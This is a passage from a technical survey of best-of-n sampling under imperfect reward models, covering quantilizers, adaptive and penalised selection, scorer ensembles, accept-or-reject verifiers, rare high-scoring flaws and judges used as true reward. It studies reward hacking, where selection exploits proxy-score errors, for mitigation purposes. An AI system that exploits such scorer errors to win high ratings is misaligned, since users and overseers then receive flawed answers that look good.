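| Quantilizer | 0.80 (q ≈ 0.135) | 0.78 (q ≈ 0.21) |

The quantilizer does better because its choices are less scattered. In the first profile, the good answers lie around the 92nd percentile. Best-of-12 returns an answer from below the 80th percentile 7% of the time and one from the top 1% 11% of the time. The quantilizer never returns an answer from below the 86th percentile and returns one from the top 1% about 7% of the time. With a pool of 64 and a random pick from the top eight, it still reaches 0.77. Real profiles may fall much less steeply near the top, which would make these gains smaller.

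### Adapting to the scores on each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between strict and cautious selection separately for each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and give each answer the weight

w = (1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, with λ now acting as the temperature. At α = 2, it is a straight line. The rule sets α from the K highest scores in the pool:

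κ = average of ln((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))) over the top K answers, and α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where r_(i) is the i-th highest score. Suppose that K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1. If the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, κ is about 1.0 and α about 1.9, which is close to the cautious end. If they are 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, κ is about 0.08 and α about 1.4. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, but they mean that many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed error discussed earlier, which has no maximum.

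The rule was tested on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and AlpacaFarm, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. It maintained its true reward where best-of-n's fell, and its peak true reward was higher than that of the pessimistic rule used for comparison.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, κ depends only on proxy scores, so it can't distinguish good answers near the maximum from bad ones. The rule is therefore cautious on the right prompts only if errors are larger when many answers score near the maximum. Second, the formula for w leaves out the cutoff in Huang and colleagues' rule, although an exact solution of the penalised problem has one. At α = 2, the formula can't select more strictly than in proportion to the score, however small λ is. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selecting in proportion to the score is exactly best-of-2. Hsu and colleagues also write the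 pessimistic rule without a cutoff. If they ran it that way, the missing cutoff would help explain why the rule stopped improving so early.

They acknowledge that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and that the formula for α is a heuristic. The formula also fails when an answer gets the maximum score, because κ is then infinite.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues lower the score of answers unlike those the reference model usually writes. They call this "caution", the reverse of curiosity methods, which reward a learning system for reaching unfamiliar situations. The adjusted score is

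r(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

for a prompt x and an answer y. T is the pattern of activity in an inner layer of the reward model, and P is a small network trained to predict it. P learns from ordinary answers by the reference model, with no true rewards. It should therefore predict well on familiar answers and badly on strange ones. The penalty costs roughly as much to compute as the score itself.

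Yu and colleagues trained P only on GSM8K and tested it on three benchmarks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

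Comparing against the peak accuracy of selecting by score alone is better evidence than comparing at one huge n, because that peak is what a perfectly tuned n would achieve. On GSM8K, caution beats the peak by 3.3 points, and its own accuracy drops only slightly by n = 512.

The penalty alone beats the score on all three benchmarks, and on the two harder ones, adding the score makes the results worse. So the improvement can't come only from giving a useful score less weight, and familiarity must itself be a good sign of correctness here. Formatting may be part of the reason, because the prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from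 976th place to first. A user could check the format directly, without training a network. The penalty might also work less well on tasks where the best answers are unusual.

The strength λ matters, but it does not need to be set precisely. In a test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the total weight. At n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a share of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. A more powerful predictor performed worse, apparently because it also predicted well on strange answers. Replacing the reward model's inner layer with a random network removed most of the benefit.

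### Combining several scorers

Another way to add information is to use an ensemble of reward models and average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from data in which longer answers were better, they will all score an overlong answer too highly.

Wang and colleagues have a formula that shows how quickly shared errors limit the benefit. Suppose m equally good scorers each judge which of two answers is right. Each gives the right answer an average advantage of 1, with normal noise of variance σ² and a correlation of η between any two scorers. With equal weights, their combined judgement is right with probability

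Φ( √( m / (σ²·(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Ten scorers reach 99.9% if their errors are independent, but only 91% if the correlation is 0.5, and even infinitely many would reach only 92%. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues cite, put a similar conclusion in a 2023 title: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

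Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-n adds a term to each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest total. The term can be the answer's log-probability under the reference model or a measure of how close the answer is to the others in the pool. The second version compares every pair of answers, about 2,000 comparisons for 64 answers and 131,000 for 512. Carey warns that maximising a weighted sum of reward and likelihood can in general do unlimited damage, because the rule may settle on one very rare action. Here the pool limits the damage, since any rule that picks from n answers has the same cap of n as best-of-n.

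In the method that Wang and colleagues call SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, true rewards determine how much weight each scorer gets. The total score is

(ω₁ − 1)·ln p(y) + ω₂·s₂(y) + … + ω_m·s_m(y),

where p is the reference model and the s_i are the other scorers. They start with every weight at 1 and adjust the weights step by step to raise the average true reward of soft selection on a calibration set. With one reward model, ω₁ fixed at 1 and no negative weights, this essentially reduces to HedgeTune.

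A weight can also be negative. In the science-question experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues simulated scorers of varying accuracy. When a scorer was right less often than random guessing, the calibration gave it a negative weight, and accuracy improved because the answer it scored highest was probably wrong. A rule that only varies λ from zero upwards can at best ignore such a scorer.

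A second experiment used no reward model. Instead, four small language models scored one another's answers to GSM8K problems by likelihood. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested on the other 1,119. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever single scorer, or plain sum of scorers, did best.

| Model that writes the answers | One answer | Best-of-n | Calibrated weights, top answer |
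|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration adds 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Much of the gain over a single answer comes from having stronger models judge weaker ones, which best-of-n already does. The calibration set had 200 problems with known solutions and up to 200 generated answers per problem, which gave up to 40,000 true rewards. A program can easily check that many answers where the task allows it, but having people check them would be very expensive.

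### What replaces n

These rules separate the size of the pool from the strictness of selection, so a user can often draw as many answers as the budget allows. The rules still have at least one setting to tune.

| Rule | New parameter | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Fraction q | From the largest acceptable multiple of the reference model's expected cost, or from true rewards |
| Pessimism | β | From ε and C if known; the experiments use the best value found |
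| Best-of-Tails | λ, κ₀ and K | K is about √N and κ₀ the median κ over prompts; λ needs validation |
| Caution | λ | By trying several values and measuring accuracy |
| SLOP | One weight per scorer | From true rewards on a calibration set |

Only the quantilizer has a setting that makes sense without true rewards or knowledge of the reward model's errors. A user who can accept ten times the reference model's rate of hidden harm can choose q = 0.1. This limits the harm but doesn't guarantee that the answers improve.

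### Correcting the score with labels

A user with a calibration set could also correct the proxy directly by estimating the percentile profile m(u) and returning the answer with the highest estimated m instead of the highest score. If the profile peaks at the 92nd percentile, this rule would prefer an answer there to one at the 99th. SLOP can't do this with a single reward model, because a weight can only keep or reverse the order of the model's scores.

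If a selection rule uses only the proxy score, its expected true reward cannot exceed the maximum of m, which is 1 for the profile u¹²(1 − u) and 0.84 for u − ½u²⁰. Ranking answers by the true m gets close to this limit with few answers. In the first profile, the expected true reward is about 0.83 with 12 answers and 0.99 with 64, while best-of-n never exceeds 0.68.

This calculation assumes that the user knows each answer's exact percentile. A simpler version uses only the answers' ranking in the pool and always returns, say, the fifth-best of 64. Returning the fifth-best gives a true reward of 0.91 in the first profile. In the second profile, returning the eighth-best gives 0.83, just below the limit.

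The fifth-best of 64 and the best of 12 have the same mean percentile, 0.923, so they do equally well if the proxy is perfect and m(u) = u. The fifth-best of 64 does better in the first profile because its percentile varies only about half as much from pool to pool, so fewer picks miss the good region. However, it needs about five times as many answers. It also does far worse if only the top 1% of answers are right, returning a right answer for about one prompt in 2,000, compared with 11% of prompts for best-of-12. The user therefore needs to know whether the top-ranked answers are good or bad, and a random sample of labeled answers will include few of them.

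Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the success rate at percentile u is exactly u. The proxy is then as good as it can be, and best-of-64 succeeds 98.5% of the time. The user then labels 1,000 random answers, groups them into 100 bands of ten, and ranks new answers by their band's success rate. About nine bands will have all ten answers right, many of them well below the top. Even a band at the 80th percentile has an 11% chance of a perfect result. If the user picks at random among the answers in perfect bands, the success rate drops to about 92%. The correction makes a good reward model worse because it fits noise, which is the winner's curse again.

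Wider bands or a smooth curve reduce the noise, but they can hide a collapse confined to the top 0.1%. Labelling more high-scoring answers, as in the mixture described earlier, helps more. The profile can also differ between prompts, so a curve averaged over all prompts may be wrong for most of them.

With few labels, it is safer to compare a short list of rules, such as best-of-8, best-of-12 and the fifth-best of 64, than to estimate the whole profile. The weighting method for best-of-n also works for a fixed rank, and avoiding the very top makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 ordinary labels, the effective sample size is about 110 for the fifth-best of 64, compared with 31 for best-of-64. The user can then apply the Safe Improvement rule to the whole list and change the selection rule only if the lower bound on the gain is above zero.

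## When does a well-tuned setting still fail?

Tuning makes the best use of the reward model's ranking, but it can't correct a poor ranking. A setting that works well on average can also harm some kinds of prompts, stop working when the language model or the task changes, or let through flaws too rare to appear in the calibration set. And if another model supplies the "true" rewards, tuning finds the setting that scores best under that model.

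### The ceiling

No value of n, λ or μ can raise the expected true reward above the highest value of the percentile profile m(u). If m is 0.3 everywhere, every setting gives 0.3. If m falls over the whole range of u (the immediate decline described earlier), the best choice is n = 1, which doesn't need a reward model.

In the second case, tuning prevents harm but doesn't improve accuracy. For example, when Qwen used the older scorer on GSM8K, no tested n above 1 raised accuracy, but switching to a newer scorer did.

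The language model may be able to write good answers even when the ceiling is low. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines 128 competition mathematics problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written 10,000 solutions each. With enough attempts, at least one solution was right for 98% of the problems. But choosing the most common final answer succeeded only about 43% of the time, so most of the failures came from choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available.

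### Verifiers that accept or reject

Many systems use a verifier that only accepts or rejects an answer, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability φ. It then accepts a share s = τp + φ(1 − p) of all answers. If the system draws n answers and returns a random accepted one, or nothing if it accepts none, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

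(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the success rate is 18% at n = 1, 48% at n = 4 and 66% at n = 10, and it can't exceed 69%, the value of the first factor.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that a larger n fully compensates for the verifier rejecting right answers. By the formula above, this is true only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. In the example, halving τ to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%, because wrong answers then make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

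The ceiling limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the unit tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

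Iyengar reports that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both this and the seemingly opposite finding above can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. For a model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, about 12% of passing programs are wrong.

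### When a wrong answer is worse than none

With an accept-or-reject verifier, extra attempts at a single task never reduce the success rate. They can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as with a program that has a security flaw. Stroebl and colleagues let a model try up to K times, giving each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison, even ignoring the compute used. With lower penalties, the best K was much higher for some models, including Code Llama.

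For any one task, the best K is either zero or unlimited. A program that passes on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first, so if passing programs are worth having on average, more attempts always help. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the finite optimum to a mix of easy and hard tasks. The model soon solves the easy ones, and after that most of the programs that pass are wrong solutions to hard ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes a similar argument about hard prompts. If the model can't solve a task and 1% of its wrong answers pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one wrong answer will pass in 100 attempts.

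A small example shows how the mixture of tasks sets the limit. On half of the tasks, each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, and every passing program is right. On the other half, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and every passing program is wrong.

| Cost of a wrong program | Best limit on attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 (don't try) |

These limits are compromises that suit neither kind of task. At a cost of 4, a limit of two attempts earns an average of 0.18 per task. Someone who could tell the tasks apart would allow unlimited attempts on the easy ones and none on the hard ones, and would earn an average of 0.5 whatever the value of the cost.

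### Prompts that need different settings

Best-of-n has the same problem when the reward model is reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Suppose half the prompts have the profile m(u) = u and the other half have 1 − u. The average profile is flat, so the average true reward is 0.5 at every n and the reward model looks useless. But using a large n for the first half and n = 1 for the second would raise the average true reward to close to 0.75.

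An imperfect classifier still helps if it recognises each type of prompt correctly with probability q above 0.5. Using a large n on the prompts it labels as suitable gives an average of about (q + 0.5)/2, or 0.65 for q = 0.8. The classifier has to use something the user knows before seeing any true rewards, such as the subject of the prompt. If the user had to label answers to the prompt itself, they could simply return the best labelled answer and wouldn't need the classifier.

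Problem difficulty is one feature that seems to matter. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted the problems in MATH-500 by how often a model solved them in ten attempts, then compared best-of-32 with a majority vote over the same 32 answers. Choosing with the reward model did worse than voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. This shows when to prefer voting, but not that n = 1 is best on easy problems, because a vote over many answers is much harder to beat there than a single answer.

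Li and colleagues also found that the reward model replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often as n grew. Accuracy levelled off after a small n, although the chance that the pool contained a right answer kept rising. They attribute this to unusual answers, because the highest-scoring wrong answer was typically one the language model rarely gave. Part of that pattern would appear with any scorer if wrong answers are mostly scattered over many values, so it is only moderate evidence that reward models overrate unusual answers.

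An alternative method, CRISP, adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, so a rare answer needs a very high score to win. If the sampled solutions all agree, CRISP treats the problem as easy and stops. A user could also group prompts by how much their solutions agree, which requires no labels. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B and a scorer that rates each reasoning step, CRISP reached 67%, compared with 62% for best-of-n and 57% for the majority vote. CRISP also changes how the model generates solutions, so adding up the scores may not explain the whole gain.

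A good average may hide failures on individual tasks. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each step the model proposed n short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors scored them. Across 60 simulated cases and three kinds of error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. But on one task, handing over a can of soda, the share fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

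That fall could be chance, since it is only from five successes in ten to one in ten, and Khattar and colleagues picked the example because it shows the effect. Their count of individual decisions is more convincing. Using 40 of the cases, they discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. In the same saved situations, the chosen action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. No filter based on the same faulty predictions could have removed these actions.

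Some methods already choose n separately for each prompt, but they don't necessarily base the choice on true reward. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) trades off reward-model score against computation, and assumes that a higher score means a better answer. Where that assumption fails, the method could use the most computation on the prompts where selection does the most harm.

Adapting n is safer with an accept-or-reject verifier, because the first accepted answer is as likely to be right as any accepted later, so the system can stop there. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early matched the success rate of a fixed plan while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Applying the leftover budget to unsolved problems raised the success rate by about 0.6 points.

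Choosing n by true reward for each group of prompts requires labels for each group. If a user divides 1,000 ordinary labels among ten groups, each group gets 100, which at n = 64 provide only about as much information as three labelled winners. It is more realistic to use two or three broad groups with a plausible reason to differ, such as mathematics and programming.

### Does a setting survive a change of model or task?

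A tuned n seems to carry over to new prompts of the same kind. *Whether or Where?* tested this on its 65 combinations of reward model and task, using half of the prompts in each to decide whether to limit n and the other half to measure the result. This approach gained an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using n = 32. Nearly all of the improvement came from six combinations, all on programming problems, where the gain averaged 9.2 points.

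There is much less reason to expect a setting to keep working after the system changes. The same paper used a fixed set of answers to MATH-500 problems and varied only the input to a reward model based on Tulu 3. With the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and hardly changed up to n = 256. With the answer alone, it peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format produced no clear fall, so the format probably mattered more than the missing question. A software update that changes how a system formats its messages could therefore invalidate a careful calibration.

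A fixed score threshold can also fail when the language model changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. Best-of-n avoids this problem because raising all scores equally doesn't change their ranking, but a new language model can still change the profile m(u).

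The best way to use a verifier can also depend on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent solved 32.5% of problems with one attempt. Rejecting attempts that a language model rated unlikely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter discarded some correct solutions and there was no second attempt to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was the better choice.

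A scorer that works well on one task may work poorly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded on 86% to 93% of problems, depending on the number of answers, compared with about 81% for selection by language model judges. On GPQA, the same method succeeded on about 43%, while filtering with a single call to a judge reached 46% to 49%.

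Khattar and colleagues used soft selection to try to limit the harm from their faulty simulators. With 75 candidates, the best strictness they tested was 16 when the simulated arm responded too weakly (a gain of 4.3 points over always taking the top action), 8 when it responded too strongly (4.4 points) and 2 when the predicted object positions were noisy (1.3 points). They picked each strictness on the same episodes they used to measure its gain, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

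For the arm that responded too strongly, refitting the relative weight of safety and task progress in the score raised safe completion from 68% to 86% in one group of tasks under soft selection, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across 57 cases not used for fitting. For the arm that responded too weakly, refitting made both safety and completion worse.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits a model of the answers and the verifier to a labelled pilot, then chooses the number of attempts, the language models and the amount of checking. In most tests, the pilot covered half the tasks, with 32 answers to each. On the other half, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. This supports recalibrating for each combination of language model, scorer and task, but it doesn't show that a pilot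 on one benchmark would work for another.

### Flaws too rare to find

Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers has a serious flaw that always earns the highest score. Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| n | Probability of returning a flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
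| 10,000 | 63% |

A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers has a 0.90 probability of containing no flawed answer. When that happens, the estimated curve and its error margins look fine at every n. The Safe Improvement rule does not protect against this, because it relies on the same labels.

If M random answers show no flaw, the flaw's frequency is below about 3/M with 95% confidence. For M = 1,000 this bound is 0.3%, and at that frequency best-of-100 would return a flawed answer 26% of the time. A user who wants to be confident of keeping the rate of flawed answers returned below 1% could use at most n = 3.

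A 95% chance of finding at least one flawed answer takes about 30,000 true-reward labels on random answers, but only 300 on winners of best-of-100. The user still has to generate 30,000 answers and score them with the reward model. Labelling winners works because a flaw can dominate best-of-n at large n only if the flawed answers rank at the very top, where the user can look for them. If they were spread evenly over the top 1%, best-of-n would return one at most 1% of the time, however large the pool.

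*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the probabilities of a behaviour on a small set of test prompts to its risk at a much larger scale. This approach could help if those probabilities are small but measurable and follow a regular pattern, but not if the calibration set contains no trace of the flaw, because there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

Tuning can fail even when the flaw is known, because average true reward may not reflect how bad flawed answers are. Suppose true reward equals the proxy percentile, except that flawed answers are worth 0. The best n is then 99 or 100, and a perfectly tuned system returns flawed answers about 100 times as often as the reference model. If a flawed answer is worth −100 instead, the best n is 9. The choice of n can therefore depend more on the value assigned to the worst answers than on the precision of the estimates.

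### When a judge supplies the true reward

Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating against a language model judge or a stronger reward model. This finds the hacking threshold for that model's ratings, which may differ from the threshold for actual quality. Their main experiment has the same limitation, since it used AlpacaRM's scores as the true rewards.

A judge can make many mistakes and still lead to the right n. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability φ, whatever their proxy percentile. The profile measured with the judge is

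φ + (τ − φ) · m(u).

This is a scaled and shifted copy of the true profile, so if τ is larger than φ, its true-reward curve peaks at the same n. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge in Iyengar's data accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. If those rates held at every percentile, a true success rate of 60% would look like 76%, but the user would still choose the best n.

A well-tuned setting can still fail when the judge overrates the same answers as the reward model, for example because both favour length or a confident tone. In an invented example, quality follows the profile u − ½u²⁰, where ½u²⁰ is the loss of quality near the top, and the judge detects only part of that loss.

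| Share of the loss the judge detects | Chosen n | Judge's average rating | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | 14 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| A quarter | 32 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| A tenth | No limit | approaches 0.95 | approaches 0.50 |

A judge that detects half of the loss does little damage because the true-reward curve is flat near its peak. If the judge detects only a tenth of the loss, its ratings show no over-optimisation at any n. Its average rating is highest where the true reward is lowest, so a high rating doesn't mean the setting is good.

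Asking several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as with ensembles of reward models. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to random judges, instead of using one call, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

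Even an error-free reward model can measure the wrong thing. In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues also selected actions with an accurate simulator, which scored safety and progress over the next five control steps. With 75 candidates, the robot completed 49.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection with one of the faulty simulators reached 53.0%. The difference may be due to chance, but the best score over a few steps need not lead to the best result for the whole task.

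A judge's ratings are better used to predict true rewards than to replace them. In Schweisthal and colleagues' BoN-DR estimator, the judge's rating can serve as the predicted reward ŷ, and a smaller set of true labels then corrects the judge's average error at each n.
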